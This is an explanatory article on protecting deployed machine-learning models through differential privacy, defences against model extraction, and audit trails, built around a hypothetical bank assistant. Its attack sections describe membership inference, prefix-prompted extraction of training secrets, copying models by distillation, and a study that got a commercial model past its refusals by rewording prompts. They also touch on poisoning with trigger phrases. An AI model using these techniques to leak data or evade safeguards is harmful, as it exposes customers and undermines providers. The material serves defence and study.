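# Security layers for deployed machine-learning systems: differential privacy, defences against model extraction, and audit trails

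## What a deployed model can leak, and what each layer protects

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from numbers, called parameters or weights, that a training process adjusts to fit a set of examples. Once an organisation deploys a model for customers, staff or other software to use, outsiders can send it inputs and study the outputs. This exposes the organisation to three risks. The model may reproduce private records from its training data. Outsiders may copy the model by querying it. If someone disputes a decision, it may be impossible to work out how the system reached it.

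Three protective layers address these risks. Differential privacy applies during training and sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. Defences against model extraction operate at the interface, where the system receives requests and returns responses. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the system's events that the organisation keeps so that others can reconstruct and check what happened.

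A hypothetical bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It starts with a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Another company has already trained the model on general text, and the bank fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller collection, one message from each of 100,000 customers. Some of the messages contain phone numbers, account details or an explanation of a missed mortgage payment. The bank serves the finished model through an interface that receives one million requests a day, or about twelve every second.

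### The path of one request

Suppose a customer opens the bank's app and asks whether she can still dispute a card payment from March. The app sends her question to the interface, which checks the account behind the request and whether that account has used up its allowance. The interface then combines her question with the bank's standing instructions for the assistant, and perhaps with some of her account details from a database. All of this goes to the model as one long text.

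The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or part of a word, comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. The interface returns the response to the customer, and the system logs the time, the account, the model version, the input text and the response.

This process has two by-products, log-probabilities and reasoning traces. Log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens. If the bank's model gives the word "blocked" a probability of 0.5 after "your card is", the log-probability is about −0.69; a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. Some interfaces return log-probabilities with the text, which shows the caller how the model ranked the alternatives. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.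 In the card dispute, it might contain the payment date, the bank's time limit and the number of days between them, while the customer sees only "yes, until Friday". Companies usually obscure the full trace from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

### The training records

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. For example, someone with a copy of a customer's letter about debt relief could use the bank's model to find out whether the bank trained on it. Even when the attacker already has the record, whether it was in the training data can itself be sensitive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. A bank that fine-tuned only on messages from customers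 in arrears would create the same problem.

The simplest version of the attack uses the model's loss, which for a language model is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a text with unusually low loss was probably one of them. The attacker computes the loss on the letter and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

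How often the guess is right depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters, trained on up to 20 billion tokens of web text. In practical settings the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. (AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.) Fine-tuning on a small private collection, as the bank does, can leak far more. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of 82.6% for GPT-2, a small older language model, after fine-tuning all of its weights. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, the rate on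 the same data was 1.5%.

A training-data extraction attack goes further and makes a model reproduce text or records from its training data. An attacker might type the opening of a customer's message, up to "my new number is", and receive the real phone number as the continuation. In the usual laboratory test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in the training data and count a success if it reproduces the next 50 word for word.

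Commercial safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after scrambling the wording of the instruction until the model stopped refusing. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book without this rewording, and GPT-4.1 only 4%. Most attempts on other books recovered a tenth of the text or less. The interfaces did not return log-probabilities, so withholding those scores does not prevent the attack.

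A famous novel, however, has probably entered the training data many times, while a customer's message has not. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition matters. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, varied how often each one appeared, and prompted the model with the words that came just before each secret. Their attacker could send prompts and read responses, but had no access to the weights. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, was tested with the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition. It revealed none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 90% when each appeared ten times.

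This is fairly good news for the bank, with some reservations. Even with one message per customer, a secret may appear more than once, because a family, a landlord or a small firm may share a phone number that turns up in many customers' messages. The turning point also differs between models: at ten repetitions Gemma-3-1B, another small model, still revealed almost nothing. But when Noor and colleagues sampled ten responses for each secret instead of taking only the most likely one, Gemma-3-1B revealed about two in a thousand secrets in a few of the groups where each secret appeared once or twice. These hits were too few to support a firm estimate, but the same rate across the bank's training set would expose the secrets of 200 customers, if the attacker knew the words leading up to each secret.

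The encouraging result for LoRA needs qualifying, because Noor and colleagues used LoRA throughout these experiments and repeated secrets still leaked. A low membership score for a whole model is therefore weak evidence that no single record will leak. The bank also cannot use membership scores to list the customers most at risk. One score in the study separated training records from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 for several models, though under somewhat different training settings. Its AUC for predicting which training records the model would reveal was only 0.544, close to chance.

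### The model itself

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. A rival lender could send the bank's interface 200,000 questions about cards and loans, save the responses, and train its own assistant on them. The rival's model would not have the bank's exact weights, but it could perform about as well on the same task, which NIST describes as the realistic goal for an attacker. Such a copy may be all the rival wants, but an attacker could also study it to prepare further attacks on the original.

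Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The bank might distil its own assistant into a smaller one that runs on a customer's phone. The rival lender could use the same method to copy the assistant without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic called distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and accused three competitors of using it to copy its Claude models. Because permitted and unpermitted distillation use the same method, a provider cannot tell a copier from a customer by looking at one request.

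Log-probabilities and reasoning traces are valuable to someone copying a model because they give the copy more to learn from in each response. If the original model settles a dispute by answering "yes, until Friday", a student model trained on the answer alone learns only that one result, but with the reasoning trace it also learns the method for settling disputes of that kind. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes reasoning traces as a prime target.

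The research literature does not always separate training-data extraction from model extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the first as a branch of the second, because both pull sensitive information out of the model. NIST puts attacks on the training data and attacks on the model under separate headings. NIST's division is more useful for choosing a defence, because the two attacks take different things from different people. A rival who asks the bank's assistant 200,000 ordinary questions about overdrafts may end up with a working assistant, at the bank's expense, without obtaining a single customer's message. A stalker who gets the model to reveal one phone number harms the customer but copies none of the model's skill. Differential privacy helps the customer because it protects the training data,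 but it does very little for the bank because it gives no guarantee against copying.

### The ability to reconstruct a decision

The third risk, which doesn't require an attacker, is that the bank may be unable to establish later what the assistant told a customer. Suppose the assistant told the customer in March that she was too late to dispute her payment, and she complains in June. By then the system has handled some 90 million more requests, and the bank may have replaced the model and rewritten its standing instructions. Asking the current system her question would prove little about what the assistant said in March. Even the old model might answer differently on a second try, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

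To reconstruct a customer's exchange with its model, a bank needs the customer's exact words, the instructions and account details that the interface added, the model's version and settings, and the response. It also needs to know whether an employee or another program acted on that response. An audit trail keeps this information together and in order. An ordinary log is not enough, because the customer, a court or a regulator must be able to rely on the record even if the bank has a reason to change it. Designers therefore try to make the record tamper-evident, so that an inspector can detect later changes. In some cases the law also requires such records.

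These records are also useful for security. NIST recommends logging users' activity so that operators can spot attempted attacks and respond, and Anthropic says that request metadata allowed it to trace some of the copying accounts to specific researchers at a competing laboratory. Privacy auditing, which is different from keeping an audit trail, means attacking a trained model to test how much it leaks, as Noor and colleagues did with planted phone numbers.

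### Which layer addresses which risk

| Layer | The model leaks training records | Outsiders copy the model | Nobody can reconstruct a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Main purpose | No guarantee | No help |
| Defences at the interface | Some help: limits on queries and outputs hinder some attacks | Main purpose | No help |
| Audit trail | Some help, after the event | Some help, after the event | Main purpose |

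The three layers provide very different degrees of assurance. Differential privacy provably limits the success of any membership inference attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, though how low that limit is depends on the settings the developer chooses. Interface defences have no comparable proof, and NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. An audit trail does not prevent attacks by itself.

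The table leaves out some serious risks, such as a thief copying the weight file from the bank's servers. None of the three layers prevents this, so the bank has to rely on access controls, encryption and other conventional computer security. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes copying through the interface, where the operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. If a thief did take the bank's weights, differential privacy would still limit what the weights reveal about each customer, because its guarantee applies to the trained model itself.

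Poisoned data is another such risk. An attacker who can slip examples into the training set may teach the model to misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears in a question. Differential privacy reduces the influence of any single example, so researchers have proposed it as a defence, but it tends to reduce accuracy and an attacker can plant many examples. None of the layers stops harmful answers either. A model that leaks nothing and that nobody has copied can still give a customer dangerous advice, by mistake or because a user has found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the restrictions on its output. The audit trail would record that advice only after the customer had received it.

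## How training with differential privacy works

Differential privacy compares two versions of the same computation. In one, the bank fine-tunes its model on all 100,000 messages. In the other, it leaves out one customer's message and changes nothing else. The training algorithm makes random choices, so each version could produce many different models. If every possible model is about as likely with the message as without it, nobody can learn much about that message from the finished model.

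### The definition of ε and δ

Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. A randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including one record in training can multiply the probability of any outcome an attacker cares about by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose a model trained without the customer's message has a one in a million chance of completing "my new number is" with her real number. If ε is 2 and δ is 0, training on her message can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is about 3 in a thousand.

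When δ is zero, the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy. Most private machine learning uses the "approximate" kind, with a small positive δ, because it needs less noise. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) warn against reading δ as the probability that the pure guarantee fails. In their example, a manager sees a noisy count of how many employees feel supported, and thinks beforehand that a particular employee is 50% likely to have answered "no". Pure privacy with ε = 0.1 would keep the manager's estimate between 48% and 52%. With δ = 10⁻⁷, Kazan and colleagues could show that the estimate stays in that range with at least 99% probability. If δ were the probability of failure, that figure would be 99.99999%.

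The value of δ has to be small because a procedure that exposes each record with probability δ can satisfy the definition. Such a procedure would expose an average of nδ records out of n, so *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends a δ well below 1/n, such as 1/n^1.1. For the bank's 100,000 messages, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The standard training algorithm doesn't fail in this catastrophic way. It satisfies a range of (ε, δ) pairs at once, and a smaller δ goes with a larger ε.

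### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the customer's letter about debt relief and thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank trained on it. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, the odds can rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, a probability of 88%. An attacker who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the same limit. For an attacker who starts with any other probability p, the limit is p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

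| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

So at ε = 8, the formula by itself puts almost no limit on how well a membership inference attack can succeed. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues describe values up to 10 as a reasonable goal for machine-learning models, though they call only values up to 1 "strong". They concede that the larger values can look dubious, since e^10 is about 22,000.

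Part of their defence is that the formula assumes an attacker who already knows every other record in the training set and only has to work out whether the remaining record was there too. The usual analysis also assumes the attacker can see every step of training, while the bank's customers see only answers from the finished model. A real attacker will usually do worse than the limit, but the definition doesn't determine how much worse, so that has to be measured.

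Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from using general facts to draw conclusions about a person. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, people will revise their estimate of a smoker's health whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, the bank's model may learn that customers who ask for a payment holiday are often in arrears, and someone could apply that pattern to a customer whose message the bank never used.

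### The training algorithm, step by step

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each batch of examples, the software calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The gradient for a single example is the list of these rates of change, one for each parameter. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so change the model in a distinctive way.

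In principle, the bank could train normally and add noise to the finished weights. But for a deep network nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can shift the final weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. The private version of the algorithm, DP-SGD, therefore limits the effect of each example at every step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted it to deep networks. Each step runs as follows:

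1. The software draws a random batch. Each of the N examples enters independently with probability q = B/N, so the batch contains B examples on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
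5. It divides the result by B, which gives a noisy average.
6. It multiplies the average by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters and trains on a batch of two messages. The customer's message has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. With C = 1, the software divides this gradient by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. The other message has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping doesn't change it. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If σ is 1 and the random noise is (−0.5, 0.8), the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.2) and the average is (0.2, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two parameters fall by 0.02 and 0.06.

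Without the customer's message, the sum before noise would have been (0.3, −0.4). The two sums differ by a vector of length 1, which equals C, and the noise in each entry is typically about as large. Someone who sees only (0.4, 1.2) therefore cannot be confident that her message was in the batch. Without clipping, her message would have shifted the sum by 5, and hiding it equally well would have required five times as much noise.

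If C is too small, clipping shrinks most gradients so much that their average may point in the wrong direction, but a larger C also means more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. The value of C doesn't affect ε, because the noise is proportional to C.

Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) gives typical settings for a job like the bank's. It fine-tunes a model with four billion parameters to summarise conversations, using 14,732 examples, ε = 4, δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and C = 0.001. Each update uses 1,024 examples, so three passes over the data take about 43 updates. The developer must fix the number of updates in advance, because the software uses it to calculate how much noise each update needs. The software blocks any updates beyond that number, and a developer who stops early has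 added more noise than the guarantee required.

### Adding up the privacy cost

Every update draws on private data and so uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest rule for calculating the total privacy loss, basic composition, adds up the ε values and the δ values separately. Under this rule, 10,000 updates with ε = 0.01 each would have a total ε of 100, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

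Basic composition greatly overestimates the total privacy loss because it assumes that every update reveals as much as it possibly could. The noise makes the customer's message look present in some updates and absent in others, so the evidence partly cancels out. Advanced composition accounts for this and gives a total ε of about 5.8 for the same 10,000 updates, if we accept a δ of 10⁻⁵. When the ε of each step is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

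Choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss further, because a message outside the batch has no effect on that update and the attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given message. If an update would satisfy ε-differential privacy for the messages in its batch, then sampling each message with probability q lowers the privacy loss to roughly q(e^ε − 1) for the dataset as a whole. With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 shrinks to about 0.017. This effect, called amplification by sampling, weakens quickly as the ε of a single update grows, because the privacy loss for the dataset grows exponentially with it.

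A privacy accountant is software that tracks how much privacy is lost over all the updates. Abadi and colleagues introduced one, the moments accountant, that uses the exact shape of the Gaussian noise. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. For each update, and for each of a range of values λ, the accountant calculates α(λ), the logarithm of the expected value of e^(λ × privacy loss). It adds up α(λ) over all the updates, then uses the total to find the λ that gives the smallest δ = e^(α(λ) − λε) for the chosen ε.

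Abadi and colleagues compared this method with the best general rule available at the time, the strong composition theorem. They set q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Passes over the data | Updates | ε by strong composition | ε by moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

In each row, both methods analyse the same training run, with the same noise and the same finished model, so only the proof improves. For an attacker who starts at even odds, the limit after 100 passes falls from 99.99% to 78%. The figures would apply to the bank if it used 1,000 messages per update, except that it should choose a smaller δ, since 10⁻⁵ is exactly one divided by its number of messages.

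Newer accountants have tightened the bounds further. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a million training records, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1. After one pass, an accountant based on Rényi differential privacy, which is closely related to the moments method, gives ε = 1.2, while one that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss gives 0.59. After 100 passes the figures are 4.95 and 4.62, so the advantage is largest for short runs, such as many fine-tuning jobs.

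Even a correct (ε, δ) pair can be misleading about how private a training run is. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a published image-classification setup and asked what share of the training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. The full analysis gave an upper limit of 61%, whereas the ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone gave one of 99.95%. Values of ε at different δ are also not comparable. For example, a run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

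Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a single number, μ, instead. A guarantee of μ means that telling the two versions of training apart is at least as hard as telling, from one random draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on μ. For DP-SGD, μ summarises the full analysis almost exactly.

### When the software samples differently from the proof

All these calculations assume Poisson sampling, the method of drawing batches described in step 1 above. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and works through them in order, which is more convenient. Developers have commonly reported the ε for Poisson sampling anyway, a practice that Ponomareva and colleagues trace to the experiments of Abadi and colleagues.

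*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that shuffling can give a substantially weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling with the same noise. That result covered a single pass over the data, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended it to several passes. Google DeepMind's tutorial also shuffles its examples, so a guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling would not strictly apply to it.

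*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that, in one pass of shuffled training with M updates, a worst-case attacker has a large advantage if the noise multiplier σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). With 100 updates, this threshold is about 0.33. Below it, an attacker could keep the rates of false alarms and missed members both to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. The noise multipliers of 2 to 8 in the experiments of Abadi and colleagues are far above this threshold, but exceeding it does not prove that a run is private.

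The bank can avoid the problem by using Poisson sampling, which is awkward mainly when the data do not fit in memory, and 100,000 short messages fit easily. For larger datasets, Chua, Kumar and colleagues describe a way to do it with massively parallel computation. A developer who has to shuffle should at least report the mismatch and, as Ponomareva and colleagues recommend, state a guarantee that doesn't rely on amplification.

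### Why large batches help

In step 4, the software adds the same amount of noise to the sum whether the batch contains 100 messages or 1,000. Dividing by the batch size then leaves noise of σC/100 in each entry of the average for the smaller batch and σC/1,000 for the larger, so the larger batch gives a much clearer signal about how to improve the model.

A larger batch weakens privacy, since each message takes part in more updates and amplification by sampling becomes weaker. To keep the same ε, the bank must raise σ. With a large dataset the increase is small at first, so the larger batch still improves accuracy. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the gains start to fade at a batch size of around n√(ε/T), where T is the number of updates. For the bank, with ε = 2 and 1,000 updates, that is about 4,500 messages per batch. Training would then take some 45 passes over the data, so the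 better accuracy would require more computation.

Abadi and colleagues found that a much smaller batch worked best, roughly the square root of the number of examples, or about 316 for the bank. However, they kept the noise multiplier and the total privacy budget fixed, so a larger batch allowed fewer passes over the data. Ponomareva and colleagues keep the number of updates fixed and let the computation grow with the batch. Their advice makes more sense for a bank that has the extra computing time.

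A large batch doesn't have to fit into memory at once. The software can process a few examples at a time, clip their gradients, keep a running sum and add the noise only when the batch is complete. Google DeepMind's tutorial builds each batch of 1,024 examples from 64 groups of 16.

### What happens after training

Once the bank has a private model, it can do anything with it without weakening the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. This is called the post-processing property. The bank can answer a million requests a day, compress the model or distil it into a smaller one for phones, and ε and δ stay the same. Attackers can't weaken the guarantee either, even with cleverer questions or faster computers.

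An alternative, private prediction, trains the model in the ordinary way and protects each answer as the system produces it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, point out an advantage of this approach for a model behind an interface. DP-SGD reduces accuracy to protect against an attacker who has the weights, but the interface already prevents access to them. However, conventional private prediction uses some of the privacy budget on every token it releases. In PMixED, a system of this kind for language models, planning for more tokens under a fixed budget pushes the answers closer to those of a public model that never saw the private data. For a service as busy as the bank's, using the budget once during training is more practical and also protects the data if someone steals the weights.

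Post-processing doesn't cover further use of the messages. If the bank trains a new model on them every month, the privacy losses from those runs add up. Trial runs to choose the learning rate or the clipping length also add to the total, unless the bank does them on other data. The guarantee also doesn't cover account details that the interface looks up and adds to a customer's question, because those details didn't go through the private training.

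### Repeated records and the unit of privacy

The definition covers one record at a time. If five members of a family each send the bank a message containing their shared phone number, removing all five messages takes five steps between neighbouring datasets. Each step can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so all five together can change it by a factor of up to e^(5ε). In general, pure ε-differential privacy weakens to kε for k copies of a record. This property, called group privacy, is consistent with Noor and colleagues' finding that repeated secrets are much easier to extract, although their models were not trained with differential privacy.

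With approximate differential privacy, δ deteriorates even faster, because (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. If the bank trains with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for the five messages has ε = 10 and a δ of about 0.11, which is close to worthless. Ponomareva and colleagues show that if each customer contributed up to 20 messages, even a bank that started with ε = 2 and a δ of only 10⁻²⁴ would have a guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a whole customer.

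A better solution is to make the customer the unit of privacy, so that the guarantee covers all of a customer's data as one record. The algorithm must then sample and clip by customer. DP-FedAvg, a method Ponomareva and colleagues describe, draws a random group of customers. For each customer, it starts from the current model, runs a few ordinary training steps on all of that customer's messages and records how far the parameters moved. It clips this whole change to length C, so a customer with 20 messages can have no more influence than a customer with one. It then adds up the clipped changes for the group and adds noise to the sum.

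The bank's original dataset has one message per customer, so protecting each record protects each customer only if the software keeps each message in one record. DP-SGD normally protects one row of a batch, which for a language model is a sequence of tokens with a fixed maximum length. If the maximum is 512 tokens and the software splits longer messages, a 600-token message becomes two records, and the customer's ε doubles under group privacy. The same per-record ε therefore protects much less text with sequences of 32 tokens than with sequences of 128.

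The strength of a guarantee at a given ε also depends on the rule for neighbouring datasets. Some guarantees cover replacing one record with any other, rather than only adding or removing one. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so such a guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε. Comparing two published values of ε requires knowing both the unit of privacy and the rule for neighbours.

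### Alternatives for other situations

DP-SGD suits the bank, which holds all the messages in one place and trains a model with gradients. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is an alternative for classification, such as sorting incoming messages into complaints, fraud reports and loan questions. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. The bank would divide its 100,000 messages among, say, 250 separate models, called teachers, with 400 messages each. It would then show the teachers some non-private messages, let them vote on each one's category, add random noise to the vote counts and keep only the winning category. A new model, the student, would learn from these labelled examples, and the bank would deploy only the student.

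Each private message influences just one teacher, so it can change only one vote in each round of voting, and the noise can hide that change. The privacy loss is lower when the teachers agree. It grows with the number of rounds used to train the student and stops growing once the student is finished. In one experiment with 1,000 rounds, a general composition rule gave ε of about 26, while an analysis that took the teachers' agreement into account gave 8.19. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), the teachers therefore answer only when they largely agree and the student is still unsure.

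PATE works with any type of classifier, including those trained without gradients. But it needs suitable public data, and training hundreds of teachers takes a lot of computation if each is a large model. Ponomareva and colleagues also doubt that the voting procedure extends to models that generate text, so PATE is a poor choice for the bank's assistant.

DP-FTRL is useful when the developer cannot draw random batches. The main example is federated learning, in which phones train a model on their owners' data and send only model updates to a central server. The server has to work with whichever phones are available, so it cannot rely on amplification by sampling. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues designed DP-FTRL to work without this amplification (*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, 2021).

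DP-SGD adds fresh noise to every gradient, so after seven updates the model contains seven portions of noise. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to sums over blocks of updates, and builds the running total from as few blocks as possible. For seven updates, it can combine the sums for updates 1 to 4, updates 5 to 6 and update 7, so the total contains only three portions of noise. Each gradient belongs to several overlapping blocks, so each block needs more noise than a single gradient would. But the number of blocks in each total grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, so over a long run the total contains less noise than it would with DP-SGD.

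In experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, DP-FTRL clearly outperformed DP-SGD without amplification, and at moderate to large values of ε it also outperformed DP-SGD with amplification. They later corrected part of the privacy calculation because they had overlooked that a user whose data come up in several passes can contribute to the same block more than once. After the correction, DP-FTRL needed a larger ε to outperform amplified DP-SGD in runs with many passes.

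## Where differential privacy is applied in production, and which leaks it stops

An organisation can apply differential privacy at five points, each of which protects different data: pre-training the base model, fine-tuning it, training a model jointly across phones on their owners' data, generating artificial training data, and answering questions with the finished system.

| Where the noise goes in | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves out |
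|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The base model's original training text | Everything added later, including fine-tuning data |
| Fine-tuning a public model | The private fine-tuning records | Text the base model had already learned |
| Federated training on phones | Often everything from one user | Public text used for pre-training |
| Synthetic data | The real records behind the artificial ones | Any other use of the real records |
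| Prediction | The private records, as far as answers reveal them | Stolen weights |

None of the five covers account details that the interface puts into a prompt, so database access controls have to keep another customer's balance out of the prompt.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Google pre-trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy. The unit of privacy is one sequence of tokens. If the bank built its assistant on VaultGemma, the private pre-training would give some protection to a complaint a customer had once posted on a public forum, but none to her message to the bank. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy on planted email addresses and phone numbers, and the model revealed nearly half of those that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

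Private fine-tuning has the opposite gap. It protects the bank's 100,000 messages, but if a landlord's phone number is on a public web page, the base model may already have memorised it. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's software for this kind of fine-tuning and defines the threat only as the extraction of a specific fine-tuning dataset.

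### Training on users' phones

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, is a well-documented production use of differential privacy. Its language models, which suggest the next word or rank candidate words, have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google trained and deployed more than twenty of these models with DP-FTRL. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the unit of privacy is the user, so the guarantee covers all of one person's training examples.

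Google states these guarantees as ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A standard formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), converts ρ to ε for any chosen δ.

| Gboard system | Unit of privacy | Stated guarantee | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish next-word model, February 2022 | One user's training data | ρ = 0.81 | About 9.4 |
| The group of more than twenty models | One user's training data | ρ from 0.2 to 2 | About 4.5 to 15.6 |
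| Discovery of new words, US English | Words that users contribute | ε = 0.315, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.315 |

Google adds Gaussian noise, so its ρ of 0.81 corresponds to about 1.27 on the μ scale that Gomez and colleagues recommend. At that level, an attacker who starts at even odds can guess correctly at most 74% of the time. The protection looks almost worthless when it is reported as an ε of 9.4, because that figure alone would allow the same attacker to reach 99.99% certainty.

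The last row of the table comes from *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The system uses local differential privacy, in which each phone randomises its contribution before sending it. Combining the contributions anonymously then gives the much stronger guarantee for the published result.

The privacy guarantee for the language models weakens the more often the same phone takes part in training. Each round needs at least 6,500 phones, and a timer on each phone stops it from rejoining too soon. With a million phones, the same phone could return after about 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds might use it twenty times. Xu and colleagues therefore found strong guarantees hard to reach for languages with few users. Pre-training on public web pages cut about 1,000 rounds from one run. This improves the guarantee for phone users,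 but not for people whose details are on those pages.

Using more phones per round also helps. In one comparison, thirteen times as many phones allowed thirteen times as much noise with about the same accuracy. The server adds this noise, so users have to trust Google to handle their phones' updates properly before it does. For two of the models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates.

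### Synthetic data

The bank could instead use DP-SGD to train a text generator on the real messages and have it write 200,000 fictional ones. Developers could read these, debug software with them and train new models on them every month without increasing ε, because of the post-processing property. This is an advantage over private fine-tuning for a bank that retrains often.

For tables of data, Near and Darais (2023) describe a simpler method in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. It counts the records in each category, adds noise to the counts and draws fictional records in the resulting proportions. To preserve a link between age and missed payments, the bank would have to count every combination of the two, so each group would contain fewer customers and the noise would distort the proportions more. Even so, they judged this method much better than deep learning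 for simple tables. They also warn that synthetic data made without differential privacy can expose the people in the original data.

### Protecting answers instead of weights

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani object that DP-SGD sacrifices accuracy to protect against an attacker who has the model's weights, even though customers see only the model's text. They add noise to the answers instead.

The system divides the private records into 128 overlapping sets, with each record in exactly half of them. For each set, it trains a small add-on to a public model, then secretly picks one of the 128 resulting versions as the real one. All the versions vote on each token. If they agree, the system releases the token without adding noise. If they disagree, it adds noise to the real version's vote, and the amount depends on the disagreement.

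In tests on Wikipedia text with GPT-2, this kept at least 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning while limiting membership inference to 51.08% accuracy after a million tokens. Under matching limits, PMixED, the older system for private prediction, kept only 1% to 3% of its possible benefit at that volume.

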